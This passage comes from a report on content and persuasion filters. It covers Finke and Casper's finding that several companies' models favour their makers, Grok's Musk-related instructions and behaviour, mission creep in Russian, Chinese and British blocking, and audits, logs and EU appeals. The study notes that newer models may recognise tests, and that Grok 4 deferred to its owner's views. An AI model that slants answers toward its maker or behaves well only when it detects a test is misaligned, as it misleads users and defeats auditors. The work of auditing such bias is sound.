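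The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance and found no sign that the graders favoured their own makers. But the differences for Anthropic and OpenAI are too small to notice in an ordinary conversation.

Among the four companies whose models showed partiality, each company's newest model was the least partial, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only slightly lower (0.031) than the much older GPT-4o (0.032). The companies may be improving, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. A keyword search suggested that 22% of Anthropic models' responses about Anthropic expressed doubt that the story was real, compared with 9% of their responses about other companies. Two Anthropic models, and no others in the study, sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that the user should weigh the answer accordingly.

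The study cannot show why the models behave this way. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or train it on employees' writing that happens to be flattering. The behavior might also emerge on its own in a model that has information about who made it. The cause affects who is to blame, but the effect on readers would be the same.

Even a slight bias could matter in a filter, because a small increase in an article's score can push it over the threshold for blocking. Suppose 600 articles criticise the operator, and an impartial model gives them manipulation scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter blocks 100 of them. If the operator's own model scores each article 0.05 higher, it blocks 150. However, Finke and Casper tested how models discuss news, not how they filter it.

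### Grok's instructions about Elon Musk

An operator can produce a much larger effect with one line of text. In February 2025 users found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without approval. xAI removed the line. By his account, Musk had not ordered the change, so one employee could alter what Grok told everyone about the company's owner.

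In July 2025 users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on controversial subjects such as Israel and Gaza. Nobody found an instruction telling it to. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought because it was xAI's product. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Finke and Casper later gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about this episode and asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok 4.3 replied that no changes were needed and praised xAI's transparency and speed.

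Grok is also becoming part of a filter. Finke and Casper cite Musk's statement that Grok reads every post on X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, to decide what to recommend. There is no evidence that either episode affected those recommendations. But if someone gave the recommendation system a similar instruction about posts critical of Musk, users would see only a slightly different feed and would have no chatbot answer to question.

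### Would customers and competitors punish a biased filter?

People install filters because they trust them, so an operator that abuses that trust should lose users to a more honest rival. Some of these cases support this. AOL's filter stopped blocking the protest site soon after EFF complained publicly, and xAI quickly withdrew the instruction about Musk. When Williams explained how Adblock Plus made money, several readers replied that they had switched or would switch to other blockers, such as uBlock Origin, which sells no exemptions.

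But most Adblock Plus users stayed with the default. By 2024 eyeo counted 400 million people who "consent to Acceptable Ads", though many of them had presumably just never changed the setting. On Chrome, uBlock Origin also depended on a company with an interest in advertising, Google. Google has since removed the older extension system that uBlock Origin needed, citing security and speed, which leaves Chrome users with a less capable version.

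Competition did not solve the problem at Meta either. An internal review in 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. A consultant hired by Meta found that TikTok was stricter than Meta about ads from China. Users had little reason to read such comparisons, and leaving Facebook would have meant leaving their friends. In the Google Shopping case, rival sites had good reason to complain, and did, but the Commission took nearly seven years from opening its investigation to fine Google.

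An operator may also find it easier to improve its reputation than its filter. According to the Reuters documents, Meta learned that Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching its public library of ads. Staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta replied that it had also removed the ads from its platforms, so users did benefit. But regulators were then judging Meta by the part of its advertising that it had cleaned up most thoroughly.

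Large fines had a clearer effect. Taiwan told Meta it would fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an advertiser whose identity it had not verified. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it took other measures too. In the formula, the fine raised *M*, the cost to Meta of a missed fraudster, until it outweighed the revenue. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often.

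Customers and competitors can restrain an operator when a bias is easy to see, as it was when AOL bounced people's emails or when users could read Grok's instructions. They offer little protection against a raised threshold or a model that slightly favors its maker. Finke and Casper could detect that last kind of bias because they could give the same stories to models from seven companies. Outsiders could test a persuasion filter the same way, but only if its operator let them run it on material they chose.

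## How filters built against fraud and abuse come to block opinions

A government or company that wants to suppress something can usually add it to an existing filter that people accept because it stops fraud or child abuse. Mission creep often begins this way.

### What counts as creep

Legal scholars call the broader phenomenon function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, notes that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. The change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if each step looks like more of the same. It is contestable because people who accepted the old activity might well have refused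 the new one.

Suppose a filter blocks texts from scammers posing as a bank. Its operator extends it to fake investment schemes, then to misleading investment tips, and then to newsletters that call the city's tram bonds a bad buy. Each addition resembles the one before, but the filter now blocks opinions as well as impostors.

Blocking a site by mistake is a different problem from expanding what a filter is meant to block. Google's list made an error in its original task when it flagged the Immich photo sites, whereas a filter whose purpose has expanded may block its new targets very accurately.

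The term "mission creep" covers some important cases that the word "imperceptibly" would exclude. Legislators have sometimes extended a filter openly, over loud objections, and the people subject to it lost just as much.

### Five steps

A filter's targets typically grow in this way:

1. Somebody builds a blocking tool for a harm that almost everyone condemns, so few people object to the tool.
2. Once the tool exists, adding a category costs very little.
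3. Somebody adds a vague category, such as extremism or misinformation, whose limits depend on who interprets it.
4. More agencies or companies gain the right to request blocks.
5. The new categories stay, because nobody with influence has a reason to remove them.

The second step, adding a category to an existing filter, can look sensible every time. Suppose a blocking system costs £10 million to build and £100,000 a year for each category it covers. A harm that costs society £1 million a year may not justify building the system, but it easily justifies adding a category to one that already exists. This calculation leaves out the risk of giving somebody a more powerful filter, a risk that no single addition seems to change much.

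The fifth step makes the growth hard to reverse. An agency that asked for a category will defend it, while the people who would benefit from its removal are scattered and often don't know what they are missing. Suppose officials propose one extra category a year and a quarter of their proposals succeed. If each extra category has a 2% chance of repeal in any later year, the filter will gain an average of 2.3 categories in ten years and keep growing towards 12 or 13. With a 25% chance of repeal, the average would be 0.9 after ten years and would never exceed one.

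### Russia's child-protection register

Russia's internet blocklist went through the first four steps in under two years. Since 2007, courts could order particular sites blocked, but people in other regions could still open them. In July 2012, parliament passed a law that let the government block sites nationwide. That month, Bovt (2012), in *A Harmful Law Against the Internet*, warned that Russia was getting its first national internet censor and that lawmakers had presented it as protection for children.

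The law created a register under Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator. According to *Internet blocks as a tool of political censorship* (2022), a study by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, the register originally covered child abuse images, methods of suicide, how to make or buy drugs, and anything that a court had ruled illegal to distribute. This last category was vague and brought in the state's list of extremist materials. It was in the law from the beginning, alongside three kinds of content that few people would defend.

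Soldatov (2013), in *Russia*, reported that the next extension, a law in the summer of 2013, protected film and television companies by allowing sites to be blocked for copyright infringement. In December, parliament passed the Lugovoi law, which let the Prosecutor General have sites blocked without a court order for calls to riot, extremist activity or unauthorised protests. By Soldatov's count, Russia had four official blacklists by 2014, covering extremism, the original child-protection categories, copyright and protests.

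Prosecutors used the new power against the opposition within three months. On 13 March 2014 they asked Roskomnadzor to block Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Yezhednevny Zhurnal, three sites that published criticism of the government. Roskomnadzor blocked all three the next day. *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, reproduces the request, in which prosecutors objected to a "uniform thematic trend" of covering unlawful public events. The evidence against Grani.ru was an article about the arrest of people at an unauthorised gathering. Other early targets included Islamist sites and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and 28 copies of the blog.

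The owners couldn't fix the problem because the notices named only their domains, not the offending pages. Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion who founded one of the sites, guessed that a picture was to blame, replaced it and asked for access back. He got no reply, and the government later argued that the site still contained illegal material. Moscow courts rejected all the complaints, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the owners in June 2020, more than six years after the blocks. It found that no court or other independent body had approved the blocks, that the law did not require anyone to involve the owners, and that the blocks took effect before anyone had assessed their impact. Voorhoof (2020) reports in *ECtHR* that, in one of three related rulings the same day, the court also found a violation in the case of a site that became inaccessible only because it shared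 an internet address with a blocked one.

The political category had weaker safeguards than the original categories, even though people were more likely to disagree about whether political pages were harmful. Damir Gainutdinov, a lawyer who represented the three sites, told OVD-Info that when a page concerns drugs, suicide or child abuse images, the authorities first notify the owner and give them a day to remove it. When prosecutors ask for a block, the authorities impose it first and notify the owner afterwards.

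Roskomsvoboda, a project that monitors the blocks, counted 261 blocked sites and pages in 2012. In 2021 it counted 63,554 blocked at the request of courts and another 8,421 at the request of Roskomnadzor. This comparison exaggerates the growth, since nationwide filtering began only in November 2012. Many of the later blocks also had nothing to do with politics, because the law came to cover offences such as illegal alcohol sales and document forgery. But the blocking system was already in place when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in the next ten weeks the authorities blocked more than 3,000 sites for publishing material about the war.

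The government may have planned this from the start. Russia sharply raised the fines for unauthorised rallies and passed its law on "foreign agents" at about the same time as it created the register, and Bovt wrote that officials had been preparing for years to control the internet. If the government did plan this, child protection was a pretext, and the filter didn't drift from its original purpose. Rules for adding categories may restrain an agency that gradually widens a filter, but they won't stop a government that always meant to use it against critics and can rewrite the rules. When a filter is new, citizens usually can't tell which kind of government they are dealing with, but they can read the law, and Russia's already contained the open-ended clause.

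### Fraud and Russia's messaging apps

On 13 August 2025 Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was restricting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. It called the apps the main voice services that criminals used to defraud and extort people and to recruit Russians for sabotage. It also said that "no other restrictions on their functionality are being introduced", according to Mediazona's *Russia blocks WhatsApp, Telegram calls to “fight crime”* (2025).

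Figures from Russia's own central bank gave reason to doubt the explanation. Phone calls accounted for 45.6% of fraud schemes and messaging apps for 15%, so a regulator concerned only with fraud would be unlikely to push callers back onto the telephone network. Mediazona also cites reports that the big phone companies had lobbied for the restriction because it would bring back calls they could charge for.

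The regulator's promise of no further restrictions did not last. By the end of October 2025, phone operators were reportedly preventing new users from registering with Telegram or WhatsApp (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025)). In December, Roskomnadzor threatened to ban WhatsApp completely, again citing terrorism and fraud. Users began to have trouble with Telegram on 10 February 2026. Two days later, six months after the promise, the government confirmed that it had blocked WhatsApp and suggested that people use MAX, a state-backed app, instead (The Express Tribune's *Kremlin confirms that Russia has blocked WhatsApp* (2026)).

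MAX belongs to VK, the company that bought Yandex's news service. The government required sellers to preinstall it on new phones from September 2025, as India briefly tried to do with its own anti-fraud app. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that schools and universities had to move their communications to MAX, and that some people couldn't access the state's online services without it. Critics fear the authorities could use it to track people, which VK denies.

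Many Russians got around the restrictions. Ynetnews' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) describes an interior designer who keeps MAX on a separate phone and reaches WhatsApp through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes her connection through another country. People downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier. WhatsApp's monthly users on Android phones fell from 82 million to 57.9 million in the year to September 2026, but Telegram's rose from 91 million to 114 million, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).

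So the restrictions badly damaged one app but did not stop the other from growing. They were also blunt and easy to notice, unlike a filter that quietly drops certain messages inside a working app.

### China's anti-fraud apps

China's Ministry of Public Security released its National Anti-Fraud Center app in March 2021. Police said they had solved about 250,000 telephone and internet fraud cases in 2020 and saved people around 120 billion yuan, according to Quartz. A police unit that investigates such fraud developed the app, which blocks suspicious calls, warns about texts, websites and other apps that may be fraudulent, and lets users report scams.

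Many people did not install the app freely. Visitors to a convention centre in Shenzhen had to show they had it before entering, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's most popular app is developed by police*. One user reported being stopped for riding an electric scooter without a helmet and then having to download the app. Local agencies made it compulsory for their staff and for some students and tenants (finews.asia's *China Taps Anti-Scam App to Track User Access to Financial News*). By September 2021 it was on more than 200 million phones.

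That month the *Financial Times* reported that police were using the app to identify and question people who had read foreign financial news. A man in Shanghai said that after he visited an American financial news service, police called to ask whether he had contacts abroad and regularly visited foreign websites. A user in Shandong said the app had recorded visits to "highly dangerous" foreign information sources, including Bloomberg.

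State media disputed the report. *Global Times*' "Popular Chinese anti-fraud app slammed by Western media" (2021) objected that the *Financial Times* hadn't said exactly why the police made contact or what other sites the Shandong user had visited. People with the app told *Global Times* that nobody had summoned them for reading foreign media.

This denial is weak because a few users who had no trouble are little evidence about an app on 200 million phones. But the original report can't show how many people the police questioned or whether national officials approved. Part of this could be an innocent mistake, since fraudsters often pose as foreign brokers and a crude list of risky financial sites might have included Bloomberg. That would not explain why the police asked about foreign contacts. If the accounts are accurate, the app could keep people away from Bloomberg without blocking it,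 because a phone call from the police would be enough to deter them.

The strongest evidence that people are forced to install the app comes from Tibetan areas. In Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), a refugee describes how police at a checkpoint made travellers install the app, and reinstall it if they had deleted it by the next checkpoint. Turquoise Roof, a research network, also ran the Android and Windows versions and found that the app could access sensitive data and control important functions of the device. Human Rights Watch (2025), summarising this analysis, lists private messages, call records and browser history among the data the app can access. Users register with a face scan and an identity card, so any record is linked to a name. The technical analysis shows what the app can collect, but not what the police have done with the data. The account of the checkpoints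 rests largely on one witness, though other reports from Tibetan areas describe similar pressure.

The app also protected people. Global Times reported that a man in Shandong deleted it because it kept warning him that an acquaintance might be a scammer, then lost 200,000 yuan to a scam. Global Times is a state newspaper and had good reason to choose that story, but the story is plausible. An app that helps people is easier to make compulsory and harder to criticise when its use expands.

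In September 2026 the ministry announced a second app, National Anti-Fraud AI, which the Shanghai police had developed. China Daily's *China launches AI-powered app to combat telecom and online fraud* (2026) describes an app in which users type in the details of a suspicious situation and a language model assesses the risk, identifies the likely type of scam and suggests what to do. The app also has a news section with warnings and case studies, and a reference section with two official handbooks. As described, it answers questions and does not screen anyone's calls or messages, so it is closer to a helpline than to a persuasion filter. There is no public evidence that the police use it for anything else.

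### A British blocking system and a Facebook rule

Democracies extend filters too. In 2004 the British telephone company BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that stopped its customers from opening child-abuse pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list. In 2011 Hollywood studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same system to block Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. The studios said this was a test case and that they would seek orders against other providers if they won.

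The judge, Richard Arnold, granted the order partly because BT already had the technology, Cleanfeed, and used it for another purpose, and because BT did not claim the cost would be excessive. Without Cleanfeed, the studios would have had to argue that BT should build a blocking system to protect their films, which would have been much harder.

Other orders followed, against The Pirate Bay in 2012, sellers of counterfeit luxury goods in 2014, and later illegal streams of live football. But these orders did not lead to the third step. Each claimant had to name its targets, show a judge that they were breaking the law, and accept that the order could later change. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in the counterfeiting case that the trade mark owners had to pay the providers' costs of carrying out the order, so each extra block cost the owners more. The court orders have dealt with commercial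 rights, not opinions. Political blocking came in 2022 through sanctions rules, which required British internet providers to block Russia's RT and Sputnik.

A company can go further without a court, as Facebook did with one claim about COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed false claims that could lead to physical harm, such as fake cures. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization, it added a longer list of claims to remove. One was that the virus was man-made, so a rule against dangerous advice now also covered a disputed question about the past. Believing this claim might make someone distrust scientists, but it doesn't lead anyone to try a dangerous cure.

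On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim, citing continuing investigations into where the virus came from. President Biden had ordered American intelligence agencies that day to look harder at the question. Earlier that month, a group of prominent scientists had called for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident. A laboratory can leak a natural virus, so a laboratory accident would not mean that the virus was man-made, but a moderator or a model with a short rule could easily confuse the two claims.

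In an internal email that Congress later published, a Facebook executive told Nick Clegg that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and that it should not have removed the claim. Facebook reversed the ban unusually quickly because scientists, journalists and a president were discussing the subject in public. A banned claim about a local hospital or a minor drug would not have had that attention and might well have stayed banned.

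### What kept other filters narrow

These cases are all well known because something went wrong or somebody went to court, so they can't show how often filters expand beyond their original purpose. Estimating that rate would require listing every filter that started in a given year and checking what each one blocked a decade later. The list would include many successful filters that journalists have had no reason to write about. This section also includes two filters that stayed fairly narrow.

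| Filter and starting year | Original target | First extension | Who decided | Check on the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's register, 2012 | Child abuse images, suicide, drugs, material banned by courts | Film piracy, then calls to protest (2013) | Parliament, then prosecutors | No independent approval of political blocks | Opposition sites blocked |
| Russia's limits on messaging apps, 2025 | Fraudulent calls | New registrations | Media regulator | Companies' objections failed | WhatsApp blocked |
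| China's anti-fraud app, 2021 | Fraud | Reported questioning about foreign news (2021) | Police | No known independent check | Disputed by state media |
| BT's Cleanfeed, 2004 | Child-abuse pages | Film piracy (2011) | High Court | Public case, named target | More piracy and counterfeiting orders |
| Facebook's COVID-19 rules, 2020 | Claims that could cause physical harm | Claim that the virus was man-made (2021) | Facebook | Public criticism | Reversed after 107 days |
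| Internet Watch Foundation's list, 2004 | Child-abuse pages | None outside child abuse | Foundation's analysts | Appeals and outside inspection | Stayed narrow |
| Google Safe Browsing, 2005 | Phishing | Malicious and unwanted software | Google | Owners can request a review | Still aimed at technical threats |

The Internet Watch Foundation's list probably stayed narrow because other people could check its decisions. Widespread agreement about the harm can't explain it, because Russia's register began with the same harm. The law defines illegal images of children fairly tightly, so a second analyst, an appeal panel or a judge can look at a page and say whether the foundation applied the definition. The *Virgin Killer* case was hard, but the dispute was about one picture. Nobody could check in the same way whether an article belonged to a "uniform thematic trend".

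The foundation also had reasons to refuse extra work. Internet providers use its list voluntarily and could drop it, and they would have found a list of extremist or pirate sites much harder to defend to their customers. The foundation once took reports of incitement to racial hatred, but it handed that work to the police in 2011. Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor who audited its record on human rights, recommended in 2014 that it deal only with child sexual abuse. A filter's remit can therefore shrink if its operator's reputation depends on keeping it narrow.

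The film studios needed the providers' blocking equipment, but because they could go to court, they did not need a place on the foundation's list. This helped keep the list narrow while the equipment took on new uses. Anyone who judges a filter only by its published list could miss those new uses.

Safe Browsing has expanded from fake login pages to harmful programs and then to "unwanted software", such as programs that change a browser's settings without permission. An outsider can still test all of these by opening the page or running the program. Browsers that use the list also show a warning, so a political block would be obvious to anyone who visited the site. The weakest point is the vaguest category, unwanted software. Even in this technical field, disputes concentrate where the definition depends on what somebody wants. Malwarebytes, for example, flagged its competitor's products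 under a similar label, "potentially unwanted program".

### Changing a filter with one sentence

A single edit can take an AI filter through the second and third steps. Suppose a filter handles a million messages a day in the city that is voting on a tram line, including 2,000 scams and 50,000 messages about the vote. The operator has told the model to block messages that use deception to obtain money. Without building anything, passing a law or adding a sender to a list, somebody changes "money" to "money or support". If the model classifies one in ten messages about the vote as deceptive, it will block 5,000 of them a day, and at least 70% of what the filter blocks will be political.

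The work of applying a vague category used to limit how much it could block. In 2014 someone in the Russian prosecutor's office had to find and read the three opposition sites before asking for a block, and every copy of Navalny's blog needed its own entry on the blocklist. A language model could apply the prosecutors' phrase about coverage of unlawful events to every message in the country. It would catch a news report about arrested protesters, a mother's text asking whether her son was one of them, and a joke about the police.

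The change would also leave much less evidence. Roskomsvoboda could count Russia's blocks, and OVD-Info could trace how they spread from drugs to politics, because each block had an entry listing the site and usually an agency. An AI filter may have no such entries. To detect the change, an outsider would have to obtain the old and new instructions, or send the same test messages before and after the edit and compare what arrived. Even if the instructions stayed the same, a new version of the model could apply them more broadly.

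A filter's instructions are easier to read than a blocklist, since anyone can understand the difference between "money" and "money or support", but few people could make sense of 70,000 web addresses. A bad edit is also as quick to undo as to make, as Facebook's reversal suggests. Both advantages depend on people outside the company seeing the instructions and knowing when they change. Secret instructions are worse than a secret blocklist, because the providers that apply a blocklist can at least see what is on it.

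Another option, suggested by the filters that stayed narrow, is to use a model that can do little else. Many services find known child-abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, and that method can't recognise a new kind of content until somebody supplies fingerprints for it. A small model trained only on phishing pages, like the one in *PhishLang*, is limited in a similar way, since its operator would need new training data to make it block campaign leaflets, whereas the operator of a general language model would only need to add a sentence to its instructions. But narrow models would probably miss some of the slow romance and job scams that Google's newer phones try to detect, because recognising those takes a broad understanding of conversation. Anyone who wants protection from such scams therefore has to accept a model that could also be used to judge political arguments, and the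 limits on its use will have to come from outside the model.

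## Rules, records and appeals that restrain the operator

Outsiders can restrain a filter's operator only if they can find out what the filter did and can object to it. They can do neither when the filter deletes material without telling anyone. Most safeguards therefore start with a record of what the filter did. How well they work depends on who reads that record and how easily the operator can get around it.

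### Showing people what the filter withheld

The simplest alternative to silent deletion is a visible quarantine, a folder the recipient can open that shows each suspect message with its sender, the rule it broke and a button to release it. Recipients can then correct the filter, as the researchers did in the 2020 audit when they moved campaign emails out of Gmail's spam folder. But people seldom open such folders, and an operator could hide a political leaflet among hundreds of fake parcel notices. Separate folders for suspected fraud and suspected manipulation would make the leaflet easier to find.

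An operator could also tell users how many messages it withheld, who sent them and which rules it applied. A count alone does little good, since in the earlier example of the ten reports, a reader who knew that three were missing, but not why, stayed just as wrong. If the filter withholds 14 messages about the tram vote and a notice lists the senders and the rules applied, a user can see that 12 came from opponents of the tram and draw their own conclusion, without the operator having to sort messages by political side.

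Senders need a notice too, because they know what they sent. Suppose a residents' group emails a newsletter to 20,000 people and learns that the filter withheld 9,000 copies. The group will complain at once, whereas a reader who missed one newsletter probably won't. An operator could avoid such complaints by demoting messages instead of blocking them, so the reported counts should include every action that makes people less likely to see a message.

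The largest working examples of adding information instead of removing it are crowdsourced notes. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems on X, TikTok, YouTube and Meta's platforms that show users' notes beside a post and leave the post in place. Notes on X seem to have much more effect than the labels on AI-generated content described earlier. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on X's Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cite two studies. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared in one study, and notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average in the other. They also cite a finding that people trust a note explaining what is wrong with a particular post more than a generic warning.

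These results weaken the case for silent blocking, since a specific explanation may achieve much of the same effect. They also show that labels can do harm, because an operator that can halve a post's audience with a note has considerable power. Its labels therefore need the same scrutiny as its blocks.

### A public log of changes

A public log would record each change to a filter's instructions, threshold, lists or model, with the date, the reason, and the old and new versions. Journalists, researchers and rival companies could then look for changes that favour somebody.

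Some operators already publish material that outsiders can check. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Five days later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the differences between the old and new texts in detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). X goes further by publishing both the code and the data for Community Notes. For *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), researchers ran the first phase of a numbered version of X's scoring code on the whole public record up to 5 May 2026. Running only that phase kept the job under 24 hours. Meta, TikTok and YouTube say they use versions of X's algorithm, but according to Lloyd and colleagues none of them publishes its code or data, so outsiders can't do the same with their systems.

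An operator could keep such a log and still hide a change. It might describe an edit as "improved detection of harmful content", or leave the instructions alone and retrain the model. The log should therefore record effects as well as wording. The operator could keep 1,000 real messages on each of several subjects, run them through the filter before and after every change, and publish how many decisions differed. In the earlier example, somebody changed "money" to "money or support" in a filter's instructions. About 100 of the 1,000 stored messages about the tram vote would have switched from delivered to blocked, and the operator would have had to explain why. An outsider should choose the stored messages and replace some every month, so that the operator can't adjust the filter to do well on those particular messages.

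### An audit with paired messages

The 2020 audit compared real campaign emails, which may have differed in ways that justified the gap between the parties. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by writing pairs of messages that differ only in which political side they support. One message might say "Vote no, because the tram will empty the high street" and the other "Vote yes, because the high street will empty without the tram". The auditor sends both to ordinary accounts and records what the filter does with each.

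Pairs in which the filter treats both messages alike give no evidence that it favors either side. Suppose it blocks only the "no" message in 2% of pairs and only the "yes" message in 1%. An auditor who sent 2,400 pairs would expect 48 of the first kind and 24 of the second. If the filter were neutral, each of those 72 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would happen in fewer than 1 in 100 audits. With 2,400 pairs, the auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting this one-percentage-point gap at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. If the auditor used unrelated messages instead, and the filter blocked 11% from one side and 10% from the other, an equally sensitive test would need about 14,700 messages from each side.

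The 2,400 pairs should come from 2,400 different originals. If the auditor took 24 texts and swapped in different names, the filter might score the near-copies of each text alike, and the effective sample size would be much closer to 24. People from both camps should also check beforehand that the messages in each pair are equally misleading, since a claim can be better supported than its counterpart.

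Paired messages will miss some kinds of bias. A filter that penalises capital letters and talk of betrayal would treat both halves of a pair alike but block more mail from whichever side writes that way more often. To detect this, the auditor needs a second sample of real campaign messages, judged by people from both sides. If the operator hid just one story about itself, neither sample would reveal it. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that computer scientists can feasibly test only a very small sample of an algorithm's decisions, and that public debate has to find many of the remaining mistakes. A visible quarantine would help by giving the public specific decisions to debate.

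The operator might also recognise the test and behave well until it ended. A burst of 4,800 similar messages from new accounts would be easy to spot. Auditors could keep the dates secret from the operator, spread the messages over several weeks, and recruit volunteers to send and receive them. Using volunteers' own accounts would also show whether the filter treats people differently according to their politics.

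### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, when a hosting service, such as a social media platform, removes or restricts someone's content, it must send them a statement of reasons that explains the decision and cites a law or a term of service. Platforms also file these statements in a public database. The user can appeal to the platform, take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, or sue. The out-of-court route is normally free for the user because the platform pays. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

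The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms in six months, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. An independent tally, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces account for most of the total, mostly by removing product listings, so the total is a poor measure of restrictions on speech, and the appeals are more informative.

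| Type of review | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal appeals | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies, disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content not supplied | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 | All, by default |

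The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the others from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so these rates are weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong overall. But no court system could have corrected nearly 50 million decisions in two years.

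The Appeals Centre's 59% also includes cases in which users complained that a platform had left harmful posts up. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it could review. It upheld all 12 removals for misinformation, the category closest to what a persuasion filter does, though 12 cases are too few to show much.

A platform can weaken this system by not cooperating. In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default, without seeing the disputed content, because the platform had not supplied it. YouTube has defended its refusals by saying the centre lacked privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Privacy would be a greater concern for a filter that screens private messages, because the user would have to agree to let a reviewer read them.

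Platforms can also ignore the result. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on cases decided by User Rights, a German out-of-court body. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should comply more often. Even when a platform complies, the decision may come too late. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average. At that pace, a group that lost its leaflets a week before the tram vote would win its appeal long after the count.

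The appeals also leave the platform's rules largely unchanged. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than a law. The Appeals Centre considers human rights but mainly checks whether the platform followed its own policy. An operator could therefore win more appeals by adopting a broader definition of manipulation.

The public records also have serious gaps. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that eight platforms had published for the same period. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it had taken against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but only about 170,000 appeared in the database. X reported nearly 21 million such actions and filed no statements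 for them. It also filed almost no statements of any kind for the first 56 days. X is unusually open about Community Notes, so a company's openness about one system doesn't show that it is open about the rest of its moderation. According to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its global revenue for breaking the DSA, and it has issued preliminary findings against platforms over their appeals procedures.

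A filter on the recipient's phone would probably fall outside these rules, because it doesn't host anything. Even where the rules apply, they protect the person whose content the service restricted, but don't require the service to tell the intended readers about the restriction. A law for persuasion filters would have to give rights to both senders and recipients.

### Notes that need support from both camps

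Community Notes lets users, rather than the platform, decide what to show. Contributors write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a simple majority decided which notes succeeded, so a large enough camp could have outvoted everyone else. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced majority rule on 28 February 2022 with a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

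The algorithm predicts each rating with a formula that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gives as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater intercept, *i*ᵤ, measures how generous rater *u* is. The viewpoint factors, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, place the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings rather than from party affiliation. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, measures the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. X shows a note only if its intercept is high enough.

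Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the average rating is 0.5. Suppose also that all raters are equally generous and that the two camps have viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. Three notes each receive 100 ratings.

| Note | Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Share helpful | Viewpoint factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps like it | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 | 0.40 |
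| The camps disagree | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
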